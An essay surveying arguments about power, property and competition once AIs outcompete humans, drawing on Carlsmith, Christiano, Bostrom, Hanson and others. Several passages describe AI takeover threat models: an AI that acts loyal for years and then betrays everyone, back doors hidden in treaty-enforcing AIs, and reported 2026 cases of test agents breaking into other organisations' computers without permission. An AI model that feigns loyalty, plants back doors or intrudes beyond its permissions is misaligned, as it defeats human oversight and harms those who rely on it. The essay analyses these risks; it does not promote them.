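If nobody can enforce a promise after power has shifted, the parties might build something that can. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Carlsmith's Clippy essay, wondered how AIs could trust each other's promises. One AI can send another a copy of its program, but it is hard to prove that the copy is genuine. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that the two could design a third AI together, in full view of each other, whose only aim is to carry out their agreement. They would take turns handing over their resources to it, a little at a time, so that neither could gain much by backing out. The third AI could also examine each side's secrets and confirm that side's claims about itself without revealing the secrets to the other. Wei Dai credits the idea to Tim Freeman, who proposed it in answer to a very similar question.

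In the example of the two decades, people and AIs could put an enforcer in control of the whole prize now and instruct it to give people 70 each decade. That would remove the reason for war, but people would have to understand the enforcer they had helped to build. Assadi, who calls such systems treaty bots, warns that one party might hide a back door during construction, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the design. People would benefit most from a trustworthy enforcer but would also find it hardest to recognise one. They might need help from other AIs, whose honesty they would have to check too.

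Better enforcement could even make the weak less safe. Strong agents who cannot fully trust one another need a simple rule against taking property, and this rule also protects the weak because any exception would make everyone fear being next. If an enforcer could guarantee the property of the strong, they could exclude human property from the rule and be certain that the exception would not extend to their own. Better enforcement therefore helps humans most if they are parties to the agreement, which means joining while they still have something to contribute.

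### Kindness and the strength of liberal societies

Carlsmith writes that in Yudkowsky's world a boundary holds only because of hard power or ethics. If people lose that power, they can still hope that the stronger agents are ethical. An agent that gives other people's preferences some weight for their own sake has a reason to respect their boundaries even if they can't punish it. Even a small weight might be enough, because people need so little by the standards of an agent that can settle galaxies. If leaving Earth alone meant giving up 1 unit of what the agent wanted, and mattered 1,000 units to the people living there, a weight of just over one thousandth would save them.

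Alexander's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* gives a more general reason for hope, which is that liberal societies have done much better than a cynic would predict. Alexander explains part of their success by reciprocity. Some animals began to cooperate only with others they expected to cooperate in return, and their groups outcompeted groups of cheats. He admits he can't explain the rest, and calls it "divine grace" as a reminder of his ignorance. When he lived in Ireland, a friend who opposed abortion thought he was complicit in killing millions of babies, and he thought she was responsible for the suffering of millions of women. She still had him over for dinner, and neither tried to harm the other.

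Carlsmith adds the more practical point that free and tolerant countries are better places to live and work, which is partly why so many European scientists, including Germans, helped build the atomic bomb for the United States instead of for the Nazis. But Alexander also points out that Jews who resisted the Nazis without violence mostly failed, and he concludes that liberal methods work only where people already have a certain level of civilisation. Gandhi and Martin Luther King faced brutal opponents, but could reach those opponents' newspapers, courts and voters. Nobody knows whether a society of AIs would contain anything comparable.

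Byrnes lists reasons why these advantages may not last, though he says he has no firm view. Boundaries are easier to maintain when defending is about as easy as attacking. It may be much easier to build tiny self-copying machines that destroy everything in their path than to build machines that respect property lines or stop the destructive ones. In that case, a homeowner's rights would do little to protect him, even if nearly all his neighbours wanted to respect them.

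Byrnes also thinks copying may replace cooperation. A person who wants allies has to be charming, keep promises or share the profits. An AI could instead run more copies of itself, and if it needed more computers, it could break into the ones its rivals were using. The scientists who fled the Nazis strengthened the countries that welcomed them, but an AI that can create its own scientists has less reason to take in outsiders.

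A patient AI could also be a problem, because it might act as a loyal friend for years and then betray everyone as soon as it benefits from doing so. Very few people can do this. Most of us are cooperative by temperament, and those who aren't tend to be impulsive and give themselves away. An AI might be neither cooperative by temperament nor impulsive, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it will act later than the same record would be for a person. Some AI agents have misbehaved even in the short run. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers without permission. Those intrusions are reason enough not to assume that later systems will be lawful, though they don't show that those systems will be lawless.

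### Losing protection without a breach

All these arguments are about whether the strong would break the law, but they may not need to, because laws change and the people who benefit from a law may lose their influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century. A government that impoverished its workers would lose its tax revenue, and if it enraged them, its soldiers might refuse to fire.

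AI could remove the restraints on governments one at a time. If governments taxed the profits of AI companies instead of wages, they would have less need of educated and contented citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore the public. Automated police would carry out orders that human officers might refuse. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow, so they would need an AI's help to find out what their rights were. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI advisers to tell them which laws to pass.

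Nobody has to plan any of this. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have, and a ministry automates its offices because it is cheaper. Some obvious remedies also shift the problem elsewhere. If the state pays an income to people who lose their wages, they can still eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

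Norway is a reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. It has vast oil revenue and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. This suggests good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But oil has only made Norway less dependent on its citizens. It still needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example may not apply to a state that hardly needs its citizens at all.

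*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It observes that such accounts assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Progress might be interrupted if AI companies ruined the customers who pay for their research. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, so a collapse in household income would hurt nearly every firm. Kulveit and colleagues expect that production could shift instead towards what AI systems demand, such as more computing equipment. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay rich while their influence shrinks. In the worse version, AI firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even while the economy as a whole booms.

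### Whether human property would outlast human labour

Hanson's retirees are safe only if property rights survive after work disappears. In a model by the economist Restrepo (2025), once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that society would then have less incentive to care about people in general, while those who already held power would become more effective and harder to dislodge.

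Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, and that his own argument does not depend on this. If the strong respect human property because they fear for their own, they can continue to do so after humans have stopped working. His version is therefore more useful for the long run, but people would depend entirely on AIs regarding human property and AI property as the same thing.

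Even if they did, the law itself could change. Suppose a retired teacher owns the small plot under her house, and a company would pay $500,000 a year to put a data centre there. The legislature, in which AIs now have most of the influence, introduces a 99% tax on the rental value of all land. Many economists like taxes on land, because owners can't respond by producing less of it. The teacher owes $495,000 a year, which she can't pay. If she sells, a buyer will offer only $100,000, which is what the remaining $5,000 a year is worth at an interest rate of 5%. Without the tax, the plot would have sold for $10 million.

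Every AI landowner pays the same rate as the teacher, so the tax satisfies Hanson's demand for one law. No court has failed and nobody has stolen anything. The tax is hard on the teacher because she lives on her land, while the AIs use theirs to earn the money that pays the tax. AIs that owned a lot of land would have their own reasons to oppose such a high rate, which might protect her. But AIs with most of their wealth in computers might prefer a tax on land to a tax on computers.

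Retired people today have another protection, which the comparison with robots leaves out. Workers vote to keep pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI will never become an elderly human, so its reasons for respecting a retired person's savings would have to come from its own investments or from some concern for her.

People who model this future often treat property as fixed. Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) argues that most economic work on the subject is irrelevant or misleading because it changes a few numbers and assumes that the structure of society will stay the same. A reply to *On owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues only that today's ownership could last, which makes it one of the possibilities worth planning for. The reply accepts that property might not survive, and that nobody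 will keep anything if AIs turn out to have bad aims. But AIs might also simply follow their developers' specifications, as the author thinks they do now, without redistributing everything for the good of humanity.

If that happens, some kinds of property will probably be safer than others. An AI that invests in companies has a direct interest in courts that protect shareholders, and a person who owns the same shares can benefit too. It has no similar interest in state pensions, unemployment benefit or cheap housing, which only people use. Most people own few shares or none, so once their wages were gone, they would depend mostly on the payments that the strong had least reason to protect.

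## Whether agents who respect limits can keep up with those who do not

People would depend less on the goodwill of the powerful if they could stay powerful themselves. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think they could. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and AIs with different aims control the other 1%. Whatever the AIs do to gain influence over the distant future, such as buying mines or designing better chips, people could do too, and they could decide later what to use the influence for. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy herself, and the extra mark would never hurt her.

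The argument for the assumption relies on symmetry, and Christiano credits it to Jessica Taylor. If the AIs hold 1% of the world's resources, people can be divided into 99 groups that also hold 1% each. If all hundred groups use the same strategy, none has an advantage, so each can expect to win 1% of whatever there is to win, and people as a whole can expect to keep their 99%. People don't need better ideas than the AIs if they can copy the AIs' good ones.

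Copying a rival's strategy works better for a majority than for a minority, because one way to gain influence is to work with people who share your values, and a minority has fewer of them. So the argument that people can keep up by copying their rivals should reassure them only while they still control most of the world.

Christiano thinks the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people won't be able to build AIs that share their goals. If every very capable AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Carlsmith expects machines eventually to do almost every job better than any human, so people couldn't rely on their own labour instead. But human values could stay competitive if AIs worked faithfully for people, just as a parent can protect her children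 by hiring a guard who is much stronger than she is but follows her wishes.

Even a faithful AI might lose ground if it had to respect its owner's mistakes. Wei Dai pointed out that people can't steal a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that the owner could give a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to gather resources while leaving the owner in control. The AI would work out what that meant by considering what the owner would want on reflection. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano denied this, but the strategy-stealing assumption still depends heavily on a kind of AI that nobody has yet built.

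The symmetry argument also doesn't account for one group killing the others. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that a hidden group with 1% of the resources might kill everybody else and take the rest. The others could do the same only if they knew the group existed. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing something terrible instead of copying it, but the majority has to find out in time.

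### Races that nobody wants to run

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith says that people often confuse two ways competition could ruin the future, and he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does this. In the first, every competitor ends up worse off than it could have been, as when two countries spend a fortune on weapons that cancel each other out. Both would gain by agreeing to stop. In the second, agents with good values lose because of those values. The winners are getting what they want, so they have no reason to make such an agreement.

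Settling space could become a wasteful race. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled settlers who spread from star to star, with each colony growing for a while and then launching its own ships. He argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, he wrote, only settlers who sustain the highest average speed will tend to stay near the front.

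Some invented numbers show why this is wasteful. Two civilisations are settling a hundred galaxies. Travelling slowly uses up a tenth of each galaxy's resources, and travelling fast uses up half. If both travel at the same speed, they get fifty galaxies each. If only one travels fast, it gets 95. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each has left.

| | First civilisation | Second civilisation |
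|---|---|---|
| Both travel slowly | 45 | 45 |
| Only the first travels fast | 47.5 | 4.5 |
| Both travel fast | 25 | 25 |

Each civilisation has more left if it travels fast, whatever the other does. So both travel fast, and each ends up with 25 galaxies instead of the 45 they would have if both went slowly. Both would sign a treaty to go slowly if each could trust the other to keep it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such treaties, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify and partly because nobody in this kind of race wants it to continue. Hanson (2008) thinks the character of our descendants on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*). Coordination in nature is only local. Genes work together in a body and animals in a tribe, but tribes compete with each other.

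The settlers might also have fewer generations in which to evolve than Hanson's model implies. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on. Ships sent directly over very long distances would need few generations and limited resources. But that plan isn't designed for speed, and *Space races* acknowledges that competition among the settlers could push them towards other strategies.

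### What decent agents refuse to do

A treaty can't help an honest trader whose rivals profit from lying, because the rivals have no reason to sign it. Carlsmith and Christiano between them describe several handicaps like this.

In a single deal, a dishonest agent can do everything an honest one can, and can also lie and steal, so honesty can lose an agent money but can't make it any. Over many deals, honesty can be profitable, because people who can tell which agents are honest will offer them loans and partnerships they would refuse to a thief. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how well dishonest agents can pretend to be honest, which a patient AI might do for years.

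Threats are harder to answer. Christiano imagines a minority with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, since it already owns nearly everything and has the most to lose. It could announce that it never gives in to blackmail, which might deter the minority, but it would have to mean what it said. Christiano has no firm view about how serious this problem is.

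The most effective way to gain power might also be a cruel one. A government that works conscious minds to exhaustion, or rules them by terror, may grow faster than one that won't, and decent agents who copied it to keep up would create the suffering they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith argues that the evidence of free societies doing better than tyrannies covers only about a century and very few of the possible ways to organise a society. The winners may also cause suffering without enjoying cruelty, because they never ask whether their workers suffer, even if the answer would horrify them.

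Anyone who cares about human beings has to keep them alive, which is difficult because they need clean air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release a plague and have nothing similar to fear in return. But machines depend on power stations and chip factories, so it isn't clear which side would be more fragile. Christiano suggests that, in an extreme case, AIs could put people into storage and revive them when the danger had passed. He thinks this would work, that most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

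A rival might also exploit the fact that people can change their minds. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, the easiest way to take control of it may be to change what Paul wants. Paul could refuse to speak to anyone outside a carefully controlled room, but few people would accept such a life. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. If it is easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to care about something subtler, those who want complexity can recruit in a way that others can't copy.

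Making sure that your successors share your values also takes effort. An AI that doesn't care what its descendants want can redesign itself without lengthy checks and send copies to distant stars without worrying whether they will stay loyal. Countries have sometimes spread their influence through colonies that later broke away, but this did not satisfy people who wanted the colonies to obey. Christiano compares two sixteenth-century nobles. One has very specific wishes for the distant future and hardly any way to fulfill them. The other thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, so he only has to prevent rash actions.

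Agents without good values have this handicap too, since even a paperclip maximiser has to check that its successors will make paperclips. If these checks take a lot of time or resources, competition will favour agents that accept quite different successors as long as they are powerful. That would be bad for human values, but it would also make a universe full of paperclips less likely.

### Spending compared with saving

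Even an agent with no scruples at all falls behind if it spends money on anything besides growth. Imagine two estates that start with the same wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income on music, children and holidays, so it grows by only 4%. After t years, the first estate is richer by a factor of

(1.05/1.04)ᵗ

This ratio is about 2.6 after 100 years and about 14,000 after 1,000. After a century, the estate that spends is fifty times as rich as when it began, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to 28%. After a thousand years, its share is less than 0.01%. Higher returns speed this up, as with the paperclip sect. At 30% a year, the ratio would reach 2.6 in about 20 years.

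Christiano thinks the side that saves more gains only a one-time advantage. In his example, AIs with 1% of the world's resources devote all of them to influencing the future, while people with the other 99% devote only a tenth of theirs. The AIs might then end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The majority falls well short of keeping pace, but its loss doesn't keep growing, and he adds that it could recover some of the lost influence by taxing savers.

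Whether the loss happens once or every year depends on how people pay for what they enjoy. The second estate could put four-fifths of its wealth into a fund that it never touches and live on the income from the remaining fifth, which would cover its current spending of 1% of its original wealth. The untouched fund would grow by 5% a year, so the rival's lead would never rise above 1.25 to 1. To keep its share this way, the family wouldn't have to give up music, but it could never spend more, however rich the estate became, and few families or countries have managed that for long.

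A more patient agent could spend nothing until the competition was over. It would copy its rival exactly, keep its half, and then spend everything on music. If all agents were this patient, they would all grow at 5% whatever they valued, and competition would no longer favour any of their values over the others. Some writers on AI expect this to happen and call it the decoupling of values from competition.

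But the musician has to decide when the competition is over. If her rivals are still growing next year, she will have the same reason to wait as she does now. If they never stop, she never plays, and her love of music has no effect on what she does. Some things can't be postponed at all. A child can't put off childhood until her country has won, and most people alive now will be dead long before anybody settles another galaxy.

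### Agents that want only power

Some agents would give up nothing they value by putting all their resources into expansion. In the same talk, Carlsmith describes "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He came to regret the name because it makes them sound like vermin, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. Unlike a musician or even a paperclip maximizer, a power maximizer has nothing to save its resources for. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, whereas a paperclip maximizer would regret the lost metal.

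In the race for a hundred galaxies, two paperclip maximisers would both gain from a treaty to travel slowly, because each would have 45 galaxies' worth of metal instead of 25. A power maximiser that counts only how many galaxies it has settled would gain nothing from an equal treaty, because it gets fifty whether both sides go fast or both go slowly. Its rival could offer it sixty galaxies to travel slowly. The rival would then settle forty and have 36 left after the journey, which is still better than 25. But this gives extra power to the side that values it most, and that side may ask for more at the next negotiation. Carlsmith also considers an agent that enjoys burning resources for its own sake. No share of the galaxies would persuade it to go slowly, so its rivals would have to outrun it or stop it.

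Carlsmith admits that this is a little unfair. To show that good values could lose, he can choose any opponent, and he has chosen one that values the waste everyone else would agree to avoid. Real competition may never produce such an agent, but one could arise without anyone designing it. Money, territory and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that comes to want them for their own sake will stop diverting them to other goals. Selection would favour each step in that direction, so even agents that are only partly like this could outcompete those that are less so. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism already tends this way.

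However, there may be no single best competitor. Carlsmith points out that a shark would beat a gorilla in the sea, while the gorilla would win on land. If strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, then an agent that respects limits may do well in some settings. A power maximiser would try to learn to fight both on land and in the sea, but becoming good at everything also takes a lot of resources.

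### Bostrom's contest between living well and multiplying

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a similar contest that doesn't require anybody to love power. "Eudaemonic" agents, named after the Greek word for flourishing, are conscious and spend some of their time on love, jokes, art, games and friendship for their own sake. They compete with agents whose habits make them as good as possible at multiplying and gaining resources. In one scenario, these competitors do dull work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In another, they aren't conscious.

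People may have evolved to enjoy seemingly useless activities such as dancing, joking and poetry because these are hard to do well. On this explanation, doing them well shows potential mates and allies that a person is healthy and clever, much as a peacock's tail shows the bird's fitness. If so, art might survive among more advanced beings because they would still need to impress one another. Bostrom doubts this, because future agents might prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, just as lenders already judge wealth by bank statements rather than designer suits. Even if these agents continued to show off, they might choose displays we would find ugly or pointless. Bostrom gives the example of chiefs in the American Northwest who competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

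People today are partly protected from reproductive competition because they are badly adapted to modern life. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Bostrom thinks our preferences haven't caught up with our circumstances. Slow reproduction and long childhoods also limit how fast the human population can grow. Software copies of human minds could reproduce almost instantly, and their population might double in days. Unless something limited the copying, their numbers would grow faster than any economy and drive the average income down to the cost of staying alive, leaving nothing to spend on things like music.

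Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt the free-market argument that music will survive as long as there are people who value it, because they will pay for it. Powerful competitors might rob these people, they might get governments to pass laws against these people's interests, or the music lovers' own values might change over the generations. He thinks digital minds could check their copies thoroughly enough to make errors very rare, but that an agent may also come to want different things as it learns, grows up or gains new abilities. Preventing such changes could mean banning experiments and freezing society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

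His remaining reason would apply even if nobody stole anything and nobody's values changed. A million people may all want there to be music lovers in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution will hardly affect whether that happens, so each spends the money on something else, and the music lovers disappear. This is a public goods problem, like paying for lighthouses, except that people cannot wait to see the harm from not contributing and then fix it.

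The damage could also start long before anyone was outcompeted, since, as Bostrom points out, a society that expects to lose if it keeps spending on music may cut back now. He concludes that only a singleton could protect eudaemonic agents permanently, because a country that tried this alone would fall behind its neighbours. That argument assumes protecting them is expensive. If a country had to spend only a tiny fraction of its income on them, or could set the money aside once as the thrifty estate did, it might keep up well enough to survive.

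Bostrom also thinks eudaemonic agents, such as those who like music, might survive even if the competition turned into war. The more efficient of two kinds of plant in the same place usually wins, but agents can form alliances, and there is no reason to expect all the music lovers to be on one side. More advanced agents might be able to make permanent commitments and prove them with mind scans. Some music lovers could then bargain for a place in the alliance that ended up winning and be safe afterwards. He regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a peace they could have agreed on at the start. He claims that we have no good grounds for confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value, but he does not predict that the efficient agents will win.

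### Whether competition could produce values we recognise

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful in a talk in December 2025. He points out that fierce competition produced human beings, values included, so competition among AIs need not strip away every value except the urge to reproduce, as people fear. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. A great many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Once one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising in beating it, so none takes over.

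Millidge thinks that many of our best qualities are solutions to problems that any group of competitors would face. Friends help each other survive, play teaches animals about their surroundings, and anger discourages cheating. Later, human societies turned the same lessons into ideas such as honour and duty. He treats liberalism as a similar invention, because it lets people who disagree about almost everything work together and get rich. If AIs also benefit from working together, they may invent something like it.

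According to Millidge, agents who respect limits would keep up with those who don't only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power and something to gain from one another. They have to communicate well, deal with the same partners repeatedly and remember who cheated. They also can't be too good at calculating when breaking a rule would benefit them. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out, case by case, when stealing would benefit them. An agent that could do this quickly and correctly wouldn't need the rule.

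Millidge accepts that AIs may not meet several of these conditions. Two agents that each care about a single thing may have little to trade, and agents that can merge with each other may have no use for friendship. An agent that becomes far stronger than the rest can also ignore their opinion of it. But he stresses that an agent stronger than each of the others may still be weaker than all of them combined, so it still has to worry about them acting together.

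Byrnes objects that cooperation of this kind isn't what most of us care about. He distinguishes between things an agent wants for their own sake and habits it has picked up because they work. As a child, he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as he had better ways to travel. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit would stop just as easily, and would betray its allies if that benefited it more. Real friends care about each other even when they gain nothing from it. He thinks an AI that is good enough at planning could also do without curiosity or anger, since it could work out when to explore and when to punish.

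Millidge's own condition about calculation makes this objection strong. Evolution seems to have given people real affection partly because creatures with limited foresight cooperate more reliably if they like each other. A much better planner could get the benefits of cooperation without liking anybody. Replying to a similar comment, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce good things, and that the cooperation it rewards needn't include humans. Another commenter observed that people have been good mostly to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals isn't encouraging.

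### Whether the race has an end

The musician who puts off playing needs the competition to end, and there are physical reasons to think that some of it will. Wealth that grew by 5% a year for a thousand years would multiply by more than a billion trillion, and no economy can keep that up for long. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain territory much more slowly than an unchecked population could grow. The territory within reach is also finite, because the universe is expanding and galaxies more than some billions of light-years away are receding too fast for any ship to catch. Once settlers have claimed all of it, expanding faster gains them nothing.

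If the race to colonise space has an end, patient agents might lose very little by planning to make something worthwhile afterwards. A ship that can cross the gap between galaxies and build a colony on arrival has to carry an enormous amount of equipment and information, and an instruction to carry out that plan would add almost nothing to the load. Suppose it slowed the ship by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the ship would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a power maximiser, or about four days' travel for light. A collision with some dust would matter more. There isn't enough reachable space for such a small difference to build up, though in an endless universe the faster ships would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything.

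Patient settlers would still have to burn a lot of resources near the frontier to match the power maximisers' speed. They could stop burning so much in the regions behind it and in the last galaxies they reached. They would also have to stay loyal to the original plan for billions of years. Error-correcting codes would help, but they wouldn't stop settlers from learning something that changed their minds. If the first ships to leave gain a lasting advantage, people who want to think carefully about what to do with the universe may lose that advantage to less thoughtful people who leave earlier.

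Settlers also have to be able to keep what they reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks they probably could, because whoever arrives first can use a small part of a star system's resources for defence, while an attacker has to carry its weapons across the enormous distance between stars. The commenter puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%. If it does, power maximisers can't take much that others have already settled. Otherwise, they may take or burn nearly everything. Leaving them completely unrestrained would then lose about 20% of the value of the future on average (0.2 × 100%).

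An average loss of 20% is much less than the total loss that some of these arguments suggest, but it combines an 80% chance of losing little with a 20% chance of losing almost everything. The commenter would want serious precautions for as long as nobody knew which was true. The 80% is a personal judgement about technology that doesn't exist. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space favours defenders, which surprises him. The most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets.

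The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that some agent could set it off deliberately. Defending a star system would not protect it from vacuum decay, and an agent might need only a tiny share of the universe's resources to trigger it.

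## If the winners are not conscious

Carlsmith's paperclip sect at least enjoys its paperclips, but in his bleakest case, a broadly libertarian world, all the sentient agents lawfully die or lose out. He likens this world to the setting of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains. Ems earn low wages because they are cheap to copy, but they still think much as people do. In Carlsmith's version, the economy continues with no sentient minds left.

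Sentient minds could disappear without anyone driving them out, by gradually outsourcing their own thinking. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people have become "uploads", minds that run as software. Engineers then learn to isolate individual mental abilities and sell them as modules. An upload who does her accounts once a month sees little point in knowing arithmetic when she can rent a better arithmetic module for an hour. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan her goals and run her affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so everyone has a reason to adopt the standard. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking may enjoy it, but they fall behind those who outsource.

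The result could be a wealthy, sophisticated economy in which no part is conscious. Bostrom says this would in a sense be "an uninhabited society", with nobody there to benefit from the wealth. He objects to the machines' lack of feeling rather than to their replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind that runs on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

He allows that an arithmetic module might work well only with a language module designed to fit it, and that both might have to fit the executive module. In that case, the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this once engineers can copy modules at will and link them with connections far faster than nerves.

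It is hard to say which purchase would end the upload's experience. In a related thought experiment, a surgeon replaces someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The patient behaves as before and still insists that tomatoes look red. If her experience were fading, she would be badly wrong about her own mind even though she reasoned as well as ever. Defenders of this "fading qualia" argument find that very implausible, and conclude that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of.

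The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks one can reject this conclusion, partly by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries. But even if the fading qualia argument works, it does little to show that the outsourcer would stay conscious, because the surgeon's chips copy what each neuron does, while a rented arithmetic module may reach the same answers by completely different internal steps.

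### Sentient agents and sentient worlds

These stories raise three questions: whether we owe tolerance to agents that aren't sentient, whether a world they ran would contain anything of value, and whether competition would remove consciousness. The table separates the winners' sentience from everyone else's.

| | Other sentient beings remain | No other sentient beings remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Winners are sentient** | The paperclip sect, whose neighbours keep ample homes | One conscious paperclip maximiser among galaxies of paperclips |
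| **Winners are not sentient** | Property-owning robots whose work makes people richer | Bostrom's uninhabited society |

A conscious winner could still leave a world with little consciousness in it. Carlsmith makes this point in a footnote, and in an interview with Patel he described a paperclip maximiser that enjoys its work but might eventually turn itself into paperclips too. Even before then, the universe would contain only one happy mind.

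Even if the winners are not conscious, many happy people could live alongside them. Bostrom thinks property-owning robots that feel nothing could benefit conscious beings if they added more to the world's resources than they took for themselves. So anyone who mainly fears a universe without conscious beings should care more about who else survives than about whether the winners are conscious.

The table doesn't establish whether people may rob the robots. Even if a world were excellent because of the people in it, we would still have to decide whether the robots had any claim to their factories. The table also doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

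### Whether we owe tolerance to agents that feel nothing

Suppose a non-sentient agent buys the house next door, pays its taxes, keeps its promises and fills its garage with paperclips. Carlsmith leans towards tolerating and respecting such a neighbour, though he says he is uncertain.

Carlsmith doubts that our present concepts of consciousness and sentience will hold up well enough under scrutiny to carry so much moral weight. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. He worries that denying an agent rights because it isn't conscious may one day look like denying it rights because it has no phlogiston.

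He also imagines aliens who care about a property slightly different from consciousness, one that depends on exactly how a mind examines itself. They inspect us, find that we lack this property and conclude that we don't matter. We would want them to respect us anyway, so by the golden rule we should be slow to dismiss others on similar grounds.

Finally, he thinks liberal norms have more to do with cooperation than with consciousness. Game theory works the same way whether or not the players feel anything. People have also come to value respect for one another's spheres for its own sake, not only because cooperation is useful, and he sees little in the origins of that respect to suggest that it should stop at sentient agents. He would be much happier to focus on whatever matters about consciousness when deciding what to create within his own sphere.

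The doubt about the concept is weaker than it looks. Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends the moral importance of sentience against two objections. One is that if consciousness is physical, there may be no fact about exactly which beings have it, and the other relies on our introspection being unreliable. It seems that sentience can matter without a sharp boundary, since adulthood matters a great deal even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. In the alien example, torturing us would be wrong because we would suffer, whatever the aliens' test measured, so the example shows only that a test can be bad.

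The best argument on the other side comes from Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*. He considers philosophical "zombies", which are as much like people as possible but have no conscious experience. If he had to choose whether a runaway trolley hit one conscious human or five zombies, Chalmers would save the human, and he says this intuition is common. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would let the chicken die, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as the chicken would justify saving a thousand of them instead.

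Chalmers tentatively proposes that consciousness matters morally because things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. Knowledge, friendship and getting what you want may have value beyond the experiences that go with them, but only because they matter to somebody. On this account, stealing paperclips from the neighbour without sentience makes nobody worse off.

Van der Deijl defines sentientism as the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. Some sentientists require the capacity for pleasure or suffering, which Chalmers thinks is too strict. He imagines "Vulcans", who consciously think and pursue goals such as advancing science but never feel anything good or bad. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also argues that a person with very faint feelings seems to matter as much as anyone else, so it would be strange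 if she stopped mattering when she lost the last trace of feeling. The question could soon matter in practice, because he thinks engineers may build AIs that consciously perceive and think before they build any that can suffer.

### Moral status without experience

Other philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for moral concern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen gave a simple argument for this view, though he doesn't fully accept it in this form. It starts from the premise that anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves some concern. On one influential theory, you benefit when the things you want come about. People can want things without thinking about them, as Mogensen wants his wife to be happy even when his mind is on something else. If a being could want things without ever being conscious, it could benefit too. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen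 (2024) argues that if getting what you want is good for you, there are good reasons to think some beings without consciousness would matter morally.

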